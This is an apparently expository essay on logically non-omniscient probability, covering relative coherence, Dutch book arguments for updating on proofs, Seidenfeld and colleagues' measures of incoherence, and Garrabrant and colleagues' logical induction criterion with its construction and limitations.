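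Suppose the physicist's credences are as follows.

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The credence in H starts at 0.3. When the physicist finds the derivation, only the left column remains, and the credence in H rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. With different starting numbers, such as 0.1 and 0.3 in the left column and 0.2 and 0.4 in the right, the credence in H would fall from 0.3 to 0.25. Garber's framework therefore allows the evidence to support the theory but doesn't require it to.

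Pettigrew points out that the separate statement is needed because the discovery can't be represented just by crossing out the outcome in which H is true and E is false. The physicist is certain of E and already gives that outcome probability 0, so crossing it out would change nothing.

Garber's reasoner must still know all the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". This excludes one of Pettigrew's main examples, a first-year student who is about to test the formula $((p\to q)\to p)\to p$ with a truth table. The formula is true in all four rows, so Garber's rules require certainty before the student has filled in any of them. It seems more sensible for the student to grow more confident as each row comes out true.

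In 2004 Gaifman instead restricted the set of sentences the reasoner works with. Roughly, the reasoner must know whatever it can derive using only sentences in that set. Logically equivalent sentences can then have different probabilities if every proof of their equivalence uses a sentence outside the set. For example, the proof that $N^3-N$ is divisible by 24 when $N$ is odd uses the claims that $N^3-N$ is divisible by 3 and by 8. A reasoner whose set lacks those claims may not have to know the result.

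Seidenfeld and colleagues object that what a person has failed to notice need not match either boundary. A mathematician may know hard theorems about prime numbers but overlook a simple truth-functional consequence, or may have every step of a proof in mind without putting them together. Hacking's version avoids this objection because its boundary is set by what the person has worked out.

### Relative coherence

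For a computer program, a log of completed proof searches can fix the boundary. Suppose the program has a routine $\mathrm{con}(\Gamma,n)$ that looks for a contradiction in a set of sentences $\Gamma$, given the accepted axioms. It returns 1 if it finds one within time $n$ and 0 otherwise. The log $S$ lists the searches so far and their results, and the program calculates its prices $P_S$ from the log. The prices have *relative coherence* if they meet three conditions:

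- Every price is between 0 and 1.
- If the log shows a contradiction in $\{\neg\varphi\}$, then $P_S(\varphi)=1$.
- If the log shows a contradiction in $\{\varphi,\psi\}$, then $P_S(\varphi\vee\psi)=P_S(\varphi)+P_S(\psi)$.

The argument for these coherence conditions is the usual Dutch book argument, with an opponent who knows only what the reasoner has worked out. It still assumes that the bets are eventually settled.

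If the axioms are consistent and the routine makes no mistakes, suitable prices always exist, because any fully coherent assignment meets all three conditions. A program can also find such prices, because the log contains only finitely many sentences and the program can try values for them until the conditions hold. A program can therefore achieve relative coherence at every moment, although no program can achieve full coherence over arithmetic.

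However, the conditions are too weak to prevent every Dutch book that an opponent could find using the log. Suppose the only contradiction found so far is in a set of three sentences, $\{\varphi,\psi,\chi\}$. The conditions concern only sets of one or two sentences, so they allow a price of 0.9 for each of the three. An opponent can sell the program all three tickets for 2.70, knowing from the log that at most two will pay. Hacking's rule forbids these prices, because no weighted average of the remaining outcomes gives all three sentences 0.9.

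### Prices before and after a proof

Let A be "$N$ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4", and let B be "$N$ is the sum of two square numbers". An agent that sees no connection between them might assign probability 1/4 to A and 2/3 to B, and treat them as independent. Then it finds a proof that A and B can't both be true. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so the sum of two squares leaves 0, 1 or 2.

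The simplest response is to rule out the combination in which both are true and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The numbers are from an example of Pettigrew's.

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Price of A | Price of B | Price of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proof | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| After the proof | 0 | 1/10 | 3/5 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 3/5 | 7/10 |

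Both sets of prices are coherent relative to what the agent knew at the time. Pettigrew proves that an agent's plan for changing its credences can avoid a sure loss only if some set of weights on the open outcomes gives the old credences, and crossing out the outcomes since ruled out and rescaling the remaining weights gives the new ones. He also proves the corresponding result for accuracy.

But the fall in A's probability from 1/4 to 1/10 is strange. A quarter of all whole numbers leave a remainder of 3, and a theorem about sums of squares gives no new information about which remainder $N$ leaves. If the probability of B was little more than a guess, it should fall and A's should stay at 1/4.

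The agent can get this result by treating the outcome of the proof search as uncertain. Let C be "the search finds a contradiction between A and B within an hour". The agent could spread its weight over the eight combinations of truth values for A, B and C, shown here in sixtieths.

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is true | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| C is false | 10 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 48 |

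These weights give the same starting prices for A, B and "A or B" as before. If the search succeeds, only the first row remains, so A stays at 3/12 = 1/4, B falls to 1/2 and "A or B" stays at 3/4. If the search fails, B rises from 0.667 to 0.708. B's starting price is the average of its two possible later prices, weighted by the chances of success and failure.

So the same starting prices and the same proof can lead to a price of either 1/10 or 1/4 for A. Neither agent is open to a Dutch book. They differ only in what they expected of the search, and relative coherence doesn't determine what they should expect.

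A second Dutch book argument, with bets both before and after the search, does require the agent to follow its expectations. In the second table, C has a price of 12/60 = 0.20 and "B and C" has a price of 6/60 = 0.10, so the price of B after a successful search should be 0.10/0.20 = 0.50. In general, if $G$ is the sentence reporting the new search result,

$$P_{S\cup G}(\psi)=\frac{P_S(\psi\wedge G)}{P_S(G)}.$$

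Suppose the agent plans to price B at 0.60 instead. Before the search, an opponent sells the agent six-tenths of a ticket on C for 0.12 and buys a ticket on "B and C" from it for 0.10, which leaves the agent down 0.02. If the search fails, no ticket pays and the loss stands. If it succeeds, the agent collects 0.60 on C and spends it on a ticket on B from the opponent. That ticket cancels what the agent owes on "B and C", so the loss is still 0.02. B doesn't have to be settled for the agent to lose, as long as both tickets that depend on it have the same terms.

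This argument lets the opponent know more than the earlier one did. C is a sentence of arithmetic about a program, and the opponent must recognise that an actual search has made it true. The agent may have the result in its log without having connected it with C. The argument for the three conditions worked only because the opponent knew nothing that the agent didn't. The main reason for relaxing that rule here is that the updating argument fails otherwise. The concession is small, because anyone can check a finished search, but it is hard to say why the opponent may know this arithmetical fact and not others.

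Whether later prices balance against present ones also depends on what the agent has deduced. An agent that hasn't noticed that "B and C" is equivalent to "C and B" may price them differently, and then the balance may fail. The argument guarantees the balance only for outcomes that, according to the log, are already known to be exclusive and to cover all the cases. It also doesn't prove that a single pricing method can meet the three conditions and the updating rule at every stage.

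### Accepting incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues (2012) prefer to keep the list of outcomes unchanged. They concede that someone who is unsure of the sixth decimal of pi is incoherent, and ask how such a person should reason.

Their example shows how easily this kind of ignorance can affect ordinary probabilities. A statistician knows that a point chosen at random inside a circle has probability $2/\pi$ of falling inside the largest square that fits in the circle. But if she knows only that pi begins 3.14159, she can calculate this probability only as far as 0.6366, so she can't tell whether a bet on the square at a price of 0.63662 is favourable.

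One way to keep her coherent is to use I. J. Good's *statistician's stooge*, an assistant who sees all the data but passes on only what the statistician has asked for. Here the stooge draws random points and reports how many fall in a certain region, without revealing that the region is the square. To the statistician, the region's share of the circle is an unknown number $\theta$, and she can coherently give equal weight to every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the stooge draws 10<sup>16</sup> points and 63.661977236% fall in the region. By Bayes' rule, the statistician's probability that $\theta$ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is above 0.999. The stooge knows that $\theta=2/\pi$, and for every value in that range the sixth decimal of pi is 2.

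The statistician stays coherent only because a stooge hides from her a fact that she would understand at once. Seidenfeld and colleagues doubt that this works in general, because she would have to say exactly which mathematical facts she is overlooking to tell the stooge what to hide, and if she could do that, she would already have noticed them.

Their own proposal is to accept the incoherence and keep track of its rate, the sure loss that an opponent can force relative to the amount at stake. One way to measure that amount is to add up the most that the agent could lose on each bet. For $n$ mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case, with prices that add up to $q$, the highest rate of loss an opponent can force is

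$$\frac{q-1}{q}\ \text{ if } q>1,\qquad \frac{1-q}{n-q}\ \text{ if } q<1.$$

With ten outcomes, prices of 0.12 each give a rate of 1/6, while prices of 0.08 each give only about 0.02.

This measure fails for the sixth decimal of pi. The digit is 2 in every outcome, so the sure loss on a single bet equals the largest possible loss, and every wrong price has a rate of 1, whether it is 2.01 or 4.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore divide by the size of the stake in such cases, which gives a rate of 0.01 for a price of 2.01 and 2.5 for a price of 4.5.

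They also show that an incoherent agent has reason to keep using Bayes' rule. Suppose its prices for three exclusive outcomes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to only 0.8. Someone asks it to price a bet on the third outcome, with the bet called off if the second occurs. A coherent agent would divide the third price by the sum of the first and third. If this agent does the same and answers 0.5, its rate of loss doesn't rise.

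Another of their results shows that the statistician doesn't need the stooge. She can know that the region is the square, which makes any spread of credence over values of $\theta$ incoherent, and still update on the random points by Bayes' rule. Her credences will almost surely concentrate on $2/\pi$, and her rate of incoherence will fall to zero.

This comes closer than the other proposals to Savage's request for a theory in which people learn by computing. But it needs a random process whose chances depend on the unknown number, and nobody has one for the twin prime conjecture. Even for pi, a random process is a poor way to compute, since John Machin's 1706 formula gives the sixth decimal in a few lines of arithmetic. The results are also limited to avoiding further incoherence, which helps a person somewhat if their starting credences are sensible but helps little otherwise.

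### What counts as ruled out

Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what difference remains between coherent and incoherent prices if each person decides which outcomes are possible. Pettigrew answers that people don't simply decide this. He has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not-q then not-p", so he has ruled out every outcome in which this implication fails. If a lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in it, he would be irrational, although a student with the same credence might not be.

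This leaves open what it takes to rule something out. Hacking came to identify the personally possible outcomes with those that fit everything the person knows. Pettigrew refers instead to the person's reasoning and experience, but he doesn't specify exactly when a piece of reasoning rules something out. Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper complained that Hacking's picture doesn't capture what ordinary people can and can't infer. Pettigrew replies that his theory explains how to respond to a logical discovery and when to look for one, and that Bjerring and Skipper's work might explain how people make such discoveries.

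Williams shows that the boundary matters less than it seems, because logical facts that a reasoner is unsure of also constrain her credences. His character Sally has a credence of 0.8 that *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer C from A and "if A then C", is valid. She is certain of A and of "if A then C", but has a credence of only 0.5 in C. A norm that applied only to rules she recognises as valid would permit this. But C must be true in every outcome she gives weight to in which the rule holds, so her credence in C should be at least 0.8. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who is 80% sure that a long proof contains no mistake should have a credence of at least 0.8 in the theorem.

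Checking one's prices against the known constraints is a harder problem. With 50 statements there are about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations of truth values, so a reasoner remembers constraints, such as "at least one of these three is true", rather than a list of the combinations that remain. Each constraint removes many combinations at once. Deciding whether any probabilities fit both the prices and the constraints is called *probabilistic satisfiability*, and it is NP-complete. A suggested solution is easy to check, because $n$ prices never require giving probability to more than $n+1$ combinations. But a fast method for finding solutions would also solve many other problems that computer scientists think have no fast method. The problem is hard even when every price is 1, since it then amounts to asking whether the constraints can all be true together.

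This casts doubt on Pettigrew's reply to another objection. The objection is that a statement could be true in every outcome a person has left open without the person realising it, so the new rule would again demand certainty about things they haven't noticed. Pettigrew answers that anyone who rules out every outcome in which a statement is false will realise they have done so. That is plausible for someone filling in a short truth table, but doubtful for someone who has learned a hundred constraints one at a time. Together, the constraints may exclude every outcome in which the statement is false, and finding this out may take a long calculation.

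One could say that such a person hasn't yet ruled those outcomes out. The rule is then easier to satisfy, but it doesn't prevent a Dutch book by an opponent who combines the same hundred constraints. The three conditions for relative coherence involve the same trade-off. A program can check them quickly, one log entry at a time, but they allow prices of 0.9 on three statements that the program knows can't all be true.

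### Reasoners who have deduced little

An agent who has ruled out almost nothing can have almost any credences, and each discovery restricts them further, so the easiest way to be coherent in this sense is to discover nothing. Pettigrew gives the example of someone with credences in three sentences, A, B and C, who hasn't noticed that C is "A or B". All eight combinations of truth values are open, so credences of 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.2 in C are acceptable. Once they notice what C is, four combinations remain, and the credence in C must be at least as high as the credence in A and the credence in B, and no higher than their sum. If they then learn that A and B exclude each other, the credence in C must equal that sum.

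Pettigrew, like Hacking before him, answers with a theorem of Good's about the value of information. Suppose a person will choose an act after a calculation whose possible results are $E_1,\dots,E_k$. They should do the calculation if its cost is less than

$$\sum_{i}P(E_i)\,\max_a \mathrm{E}[u(a)\mid E_i]\;-\;\max_a \mathrm{E}[u(a)],$$

where $u(a)$ is the value of act $a$ and $\mathrm{E}$ stands for its expected value. The first term is what the person expects to get by choosing after the calculation, and the second is what they expect by choosing now. The difference is never negative.

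Suppose someone can win 10 dollars by naming a particular digit of pi and has a credence of 0.1 in each possibility. A guess is worth 1 dollar on average and the right answer is worth 10, so the calculation is worth doing if it costs less than 9 dollars. Savage asked for this kind of comparison, which a fully coherent person couldn't make. The theorem also explains why full coherence can seem like an ideal, because a person should do all the thinking they could if thinking took no time or effort.

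Working out whether a calculation is worthwhile also takes thought, which Good's theorem doesn't account for. More seriously, the value of the calculation depends on the person's starting credences. Someone who is certain, for no reason, that the digit is 7 expects to win 10 dollars without calculating. Given that credence, the calculation is worth nothing to them, so the theorem gives them no reason to do it. Their credences are also not dominated, as long as nothing they have worked out rules out 7.

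## Logical induction and the limited bettor

Someone who is certain, for no reason, that one distant digit of pi is 7 can lose only one bet on that digit. If they are equally certain that every later digit is 7, an opponent can sell them a ticket for each digit that costs 1 and pays 1 if the digit is 7. The opponent breaks even when the digit is 7 and gains 1 when it isn't, which happens about nine times in ten if sevens keep appearing at their usual rate. The opponent only has to keep selling tickets and doesn't need to know any of the digits.

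Logical induction turns this kind of case into a general criterion. Hacking and Pettigrew changed which outcomes a reasoner has to consider. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues also limit opponents to strategies that a fast program can produce, and let the betting go on forever. Prices meet the criterion if no such opponent can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount.

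### The rules of the market

The proofs come from a *deductive process*, a program that produces a finite set of sentences $D_n$ on each day $n$ and never withdraws a sentence. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. A *market* is a program that gives every sentence $\varphi$ a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 on each day $n$. The reasoner behind the market has to buy or sell tickets at these prices.

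A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day $n$ determines how many tickets to buy or sell on each sentence, as a function of all prices through day $n$. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write down the strategy for each day $n$ within $p(n)$ steps, where $p$ is a fixed polynomial such as $n^2$ or $5n^3$.

The number of tickets must also vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise there might be no safe price. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5". It is true if the price is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so a trader who bought below 0.5 and sold at 0.5 or above would win at every price. A continuous trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between, and the market can use that price.

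Garrabrant and colleagues use *worlds* to value a trader's tickets before anyone has proved the sentences. A world makes each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day $n$ if every sentence in $D_n$ is true in it and the words "and", "or" and "not" work as usual. A plausible world can contradict PA, as long as the contradiction doesn't yet follow from $D_n$ by the rules for those words. Plausible worlds are much like Hacking's personal possibilities, except that they must always obey those rules.

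Let $t_i(\varphi)$ be the number of tickets on $\varphi$ that the trader buys on day $i$, with sales counted as negative. In a world $W$, where $W(\varphi)$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if it is false, the trader's balance after day $n$ is

$$V_n(W)=\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\varphi}t_i(\varphi)\,\big(W(\varphi)-P_i(\varphi)\big).$$

The trader *exploits* the market if these balances, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

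Exploiting a market differs from making a Dutch book against it in two ways. First, a Dutch book can consist of a single sure loss of 0.20, but a trader who makes a billion from the market and then stops has not exploited it, because the gains must grow without limit. Second, the gains don't have to be certain. They need to grow this way only in some plausible worlds, provided that the losses stay limited in all of them.

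The tickets don't have to pay out either. Suppose nobody ever proves that $e+\pi$ is irrational or that $e\times\pi$ is. A trader spends 5 on tickets, buying ten on the first claim at 0.20 each and ten on the second at 0.30 each. Once someone proves that at least one of the two numbers is irrational, the twenty tickets are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. The trader then has a balance of at least 5, although it may never collect anything.

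### A trader who waits for proofs

Suppose a program quickly writes down a sentence $\varphi_n$ for each day $n$. Every $\varphi_n$ is a theorem, but its proof appears only on day $3n$. Suppose also that the market prices each $\varphi_n$ at 0.5 until then.

An eager trader buys one ticket on $\varphi_n$ every day. All of its tickets will eventually pay, but it doesn't exploit the market, because its worst-case loss keeps growing. By day 81 it has spent 40.50 and only 27 of its sentences have proofs. If nothing proved so far connects the other 54, they are all false in some plausible world, and the trader's balance there is $27-40.50=-13.50$.

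A patient trader buys a ticket on $\varphi_1$ and waits until day 3 for its proof. It then buys a ticket on $\varphi_3$ and waits until day 9. It continues in this way, so it never holds more than one ticket on an unproved sentence.

| Day | Eager trader: bought | Proved | Worst balance | Patient trader: bought | Proved | Worst balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 3 | −1.50 | 3 | 2 | +0.50 |
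| 81 | 81 | 27 | −13.50 | 5 | 4 | +1.50 |
| 729 | 729 | 243 | −121.50 | 7 | 6 | +2.50 |

The patient trader is never down by more than 0.50 and its balance has no upper limit, so it exploits the market. A market that keeps these prices is therefore not a logical inductor. But the trader's worst-case balance takes about ten billion days to reach 10. If the proofs took longer to appear, it would gain even more slowly and still count as exploiting the market.

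The deductive process may be too slow for an efficient trader to run, so Garrabrant and colleagues let the trader spend a limited number of steps each day checking whether a proof has appeared. The trader may detect a proof late, but it always detects it eventually.

### How to find prices that no trader can exploit

The criterion would be useless if no market could meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some computable market meets it, and they construct one in four steps.

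"Logical Induction" first lists every efficiently computable trader. An algorithm can go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, running each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If a program fails to produce a valid strategy in time, the algorithm treats it as trading nothing.

Next, "Logical Induction" gives the traders budgets. Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 is already down 0.60 in some plausible world and wants to make a trade that could lose another 0.80 in that world. The program halves the trade, so it can lose only the remaining 0.40. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a large enough budget never restricts it.

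The third step combines all the traders into one firm. Trader number $k$ joins on day $k$, and its version with budget $b$ has its trades multiplied by $2^{-k-b}$. Since that version can lose at most $b$, the most that the whole firm can lose is

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1} b\,2^{-k-b}=2.$$

If any trader on the list makes unlimited gains, the firm receives a fixed fraction of them, and the other traders can cost it no more than 2. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, and it is enough to ensure that the firm cannot exploit the market.

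The last step is to choose each day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing. Suppose the firm has two traders, who trade on only one sentence. At a price of $p$, the first buys $2(0.7-p)$ tickets and the second buys $0.4-p$, where a negative number means a sale. Together they buy $1.8-3p$ tickets, which is zero at a price of 0.6. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 of a ticket and the second sells 0.2, so the firm makes no net trade.

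With many sentences, changing one price can affect the firm's trades in all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Each list of prices for the sentences that the firm trades is a point in such a cube. The map adds to each price the number of tickets that the firm would buy at those prices, then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. At a fixed point, any tickets the firm buys cost 1 and any it sells cost 0, so none of its trades can make a profit in any world.

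The exact fixed point may have infinitely many decimal places, so the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$ in every world. Over all days, the firm gains less than $1/2+1/4+1/8+\dots=1$. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

The program has no built-in knowledge of arithmetic. It receives theorems as combinations of numbered sentences, such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true." The traders don't need to interpret the sentences either. A trader might buy whichever of $\varphi$ and "not not-$\varphi$" is cheaper and sell the other, which pushes the two prices together whatever $\varphi$ means.

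### What follows from the criterion

The proofs of the main theorems about logical inductors all show that if the prices lacked some property, an efficient trader could exploit them. Garrabrant and colleagues first prove that the price of every sentence converges to a limit, $P_\infty(\varphi)$. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one ticket each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. The trader would gain at least 0.20 per round and never hold more than one ticket.

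The limiting prices are also coherent. If they weren't, a trader could wait until the relevant proof had appeared and the prices had nearly settled, and then make the same winning bets every day.

These two results concern the limit, which simpler methods can also reach. The more distinctive result is that a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. If an efficient program writes down a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$, then

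$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P_n(\varphi_n)=1.$$

The price here is the price on day $n$, even if $\varphi_n$ is not proved until day $2^{2^n}$. The argument with the patient trader also proves this, with any price below 1 in place of 0.5. For instance, let $\varphi_n$ be "$2^{2^n}+1$ is not prime", and suppose there is no sixth Fermat prime. Each $\varphi_n$ from $n=5$ on is then a theorem, because a calculation can confirm it. The calculations soon become impossibly long, but the sentences stay short, so the market's price for $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ must still approach 1 as $n$ grows.

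The same holds for relations between sentences. Suppose an efficient program lists $k$ sentences for each $n$, and PA proves that exactly one of them is true. Once $n$ is large, their prices on day $n$ add up to nearly 1. For example, the prices of the ten sentences giving possible last digits of the $10^n$th prime must add up to nearly 1 long before anyone can calculate the prime.

The market prices each of those digits according to its frequency. Suppose that a quarter of the sentences "the $10^n$th prime ends in 7" are true, and that no efficient way of selecting or weighting them, even one that uses the market's own prices, changes this proportion in the long run. Then the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ tends to 1/4. Nobody has proved that these primes are unpredictable in this sense, and the same is true of the sequence in the Benford test.

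The market's present prices also come to match the prices it expects to have later. The updating argument for relative coherence required this match but didn't show that any one method could achieve it at every stage. A logical inductor achieves it approximately, with an error that tends to 0 along any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can output.

Finally, the limiting price of a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence tended to 0. A trader could buy one ticket when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, a third below 1/8, and so on. It would spend no more than 1 in total while its number of tickets grew without limit. Since PA doesn't refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which it is true and each ticket is worth 1.

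If there is no sixth Fermat prime but PA can't prove this, the market comes to assign a probability near 1 to each case in turn, but its probability for the general claim does not approach 1. Gaifman's condition would require it to. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this failure because no computable method can both satisfy Gaifman's condition and be coherent in the limit.

### Bad prices on any given day

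The classical Dutch book argument can show that particular prices are mistaken, such as a price of 0.6 each for rain and no rain. The logical induction criterion can't do this. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. In their example, a market can give every sentence a price of 0 on day 23, including "1 + 1 = 2", and still be a logical inductor.

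This is because exploitation requires unlimited gains. Changing the prices on finitely many days changes a trader's earnings on those days by a finite amount, which can't turn a limited gain into an unlimited one. If a trader looks back at the altered prices, one can rewrite it to use the original ones.

For any computable list of prices, however unreasonable, some logical inductor uses that list on each of its first trillion days. A robot that has one evening to bet on mathematics therefore can't use the logical induction criterion to show that any of its prices are wrong.

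A defender might answer, correctly, that the criterion applies to methods and that nobody would choose one that prints nonsense for a trillion days. But the reason for avoiding such a method has to come from outside the criterion, because the method meets it as well as any other. Even in the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, early prices depend on the order in which the program lists traders and tries out prices, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer one order over another.

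No program can calculate in general the day by which the bad prices must end. Suppose a program could take any sentence $\varphi$ and any margin $\varepsilon$ and compute a day after which the price stays above $1-\varepsilon$ if $\varphi$ is a theorem of PA. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin, and a day later than the one computed for it, on which the price is at or below $1-\varepsilon$. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so only the second does. But no program can decide which sentences PA proves.

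This rules out a general timetable but still allows useful bounds on particular kinds of sentences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says the theory lacks effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks and sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of this. They describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and say that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on the rate of convergence. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis about a sequence. No computer can run this method, but combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning.

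The comparison is a good reason to study logical inductors, and studying them may well lead to practical methods. It gives less support to the claim that a reasoner ought to satisfy the criterion. If a practical method inspired by logical induction worked well on some class of problems, its record on those problems would be the reason to trust it, and it might not be a logical inductor.

### Why polynomial time?

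A market can satisfy the logical induction criterion while missing patterns that no polynomial-time trader can use. Computer scientists often treat polynomial time as a rough boundary for practical computation, but it includes some impractical computations. A trader that needs $n^{1000}$ steps on day $n$ counts as efficient, although it would take $2^{1000}$ steps on the second day.

It also matters that $n$ counts days as well as primes. A program can find the $n$th prime in a number of steps that is polynomial in $n$, because the $n$th prime isn't much larger than $n$. So for each day $n$, it can write down whichever is true of "the $n$th prime ends in 3" and its negation. These are all theorems, so for large enough $n$, a logical inductor must price the last digit of the $n$th prime almost correctly by day $n$. For the trillionth prime, that is the trillionth day, and the robot with ten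 seconds needs a probability long before then.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomials mainly for convenience. If an efficient program can write down one theorem a day, another can write down two a day, or $n^2$ by day $n$, so it makes little difference that their results are stated for the $n$th sentence on the $n$th day. In a later, shorter account, they say that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". With traders restricted to linear time, for example, the same construction would give a faster market that learned fewer patterns.

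This flexibility is useful for designing algorithms, but it weakens the criterion as a standard of rationality. If no linear-time trader can exploit a market, its prices may still continue not to reflect a pattern that takes $n^3$ steps to detect. Whether those prices are acceptable depends on which traders one admits, and the betting argument doesn't settle that choice.

The market also has to use more computing time than the traders who try to exploit it. Suppose its prices took only polynomial time to compute. For each $n$ there is a sentence $\chi_n$ that PA proves equivalent to "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 0.5". An efficient trader could compute this price for itself, buy a ticket if it was below 0.5 and sell one otherwise, gaining at least 0.50 each time. By waiting for each result before trading again, it would exploit the market.

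No logical inductor can therefore run in polynomial time. Continuity doesn't prevent this, because the trader works out the price in advance and then places a fixed order. In general, the reasoner must have more computing power than each opponent it has to withstand. That makes it harder to present the criterion as a fair demand on a limited reasoner. It seems fair to excuse someone for losing to an opponent with far more computing power, but every reasoner with only as much computing power as its opponents fails this criterion.

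The reply would presumably be to choose weaker opponents for a weaker reasoner. "Logical Induction" suggests taking a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, and using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. Whether those prices would respect logical relations well in practice is, as the paper says, an empirical question.

### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence but has no way to select which ones to work on. Its users can't direct its computation toward Goldbach's conjecture, for example, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Logical induction therefore isn't the theory Savage asked for, which would account for the time and effort that thinking takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues list this as an open problem.

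*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from decisions instead. It points out that theories of rational choice usually assume logical omniscience, and that this assumption leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent. Such cases are common in game theory, where each player tries to predict the others.

Their agent faces decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Its hypotheses recommend choices and promise rewards. Roughly, the agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. Suppose an agent has to name the last digit of each of a series of enormous primes and receives 1 for each correct answer. One hypothesis might recommend 3 every time and promise an average of 0.25, while another recommends 7 and promises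 1. If a quarter of the primes end in each of the four possible digits, only the first hypothesis keeps its promise.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result about which patterns of behaviour repeated interaction can sustain. Their theorem describes the strategies that several such agents can converge to when they interact.

Judging an agent by its rewards avoids some of the problems with bets that nobody settles, because the agent comes to trust a hypothesis only through what happens after following it. But we can then say less about a single conjecture if no reward depends on it. The problem with the early days also remains, because no finite series of choices can violate a rule that requires infinitely many tests.

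Logical induction is still a standard reference for the original problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that cooperate with each other only if they can prove a certain statement within a fixed amount of computation. These programs check only whether they have a proof. *Math for AI safety* offers logical induction as "one answer" for when a program needs something like a probability for a statement it has neither proved nor disproved.

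### Sentences that the axioms leave open

The case for the criterion is strongest when the tickets eventually pay out. A market that keeps pricing theorems at 0.5 loses money to the trader as the proofs arrive. The case is weaker for sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, because the trader's gains are then recorded but never paid out.

Suppose a trader buys more and more tickets on such a sentence as its price falls towards 0. The market receives up to 1 from this trader and never pays anything back, but it counts as exploited because the tickets would be worth an unlimited amount in a world where the sentence is true. Prices of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for not-A, which were safe when tickets paid only on proof, can also be exploited here. A trader who buys both tickets every day gains 0.50 a day in every plausible world, even if nobody ever settles A.

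One can defend this accounting by pointing out that nobody can generally tell an undecidable sentence from one whose proof will take a long time to find, so on any given day the market may still have to pay. But the criterion concerns only the long run, where tickets on an undecidable sentence don't pay. Someone who values those tickets by what is true in a plausible world has therefore already accepted that a credence in an undecidable sentence should depend on more than proofs and payouts.

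Even with this accounting, the criterion hardly limits the limiting price of such a sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. This result makes it possible to move the limiting price of an undecidable sentence $\varphi$ almost anywhere.

Suppose the limiting price of $\varphi$ is 0.5. Add ten new symbols to the language, each standing for a statement about which PA implies nothing, like the result of an unseen coin toss. There are 1,024 possible sequences of results. The probabilities of these sequences, given that $\varphi$ is false, add up to 1, so at least one sequence has a probability of 1/1024 or less. Call it $\sigma$, and take all prices conditional on "$\varphi$ or $\sigma$". The limiting price of $\varphi$ becomes

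$$\frac{P_\infty(\varphi)}{P_\infty(\varphi\vee\sigma)}\;\ge\;\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5/1024}\;\approx\;0.999.$$

The added sentence gives no information about numbers, because $\sigma$ could be true whatever the numbers are like. Any trader who exploited the new prices using only sentences of ordinary arithmetic would therefore also exploit the conditional market, which is impossible. So the new prices for arithmetic still form a logical inductor over PA. More symbols would bring the limit closer to 1, and replacing $\varphi$ with not-$\varphi$ would bring it close to 0.

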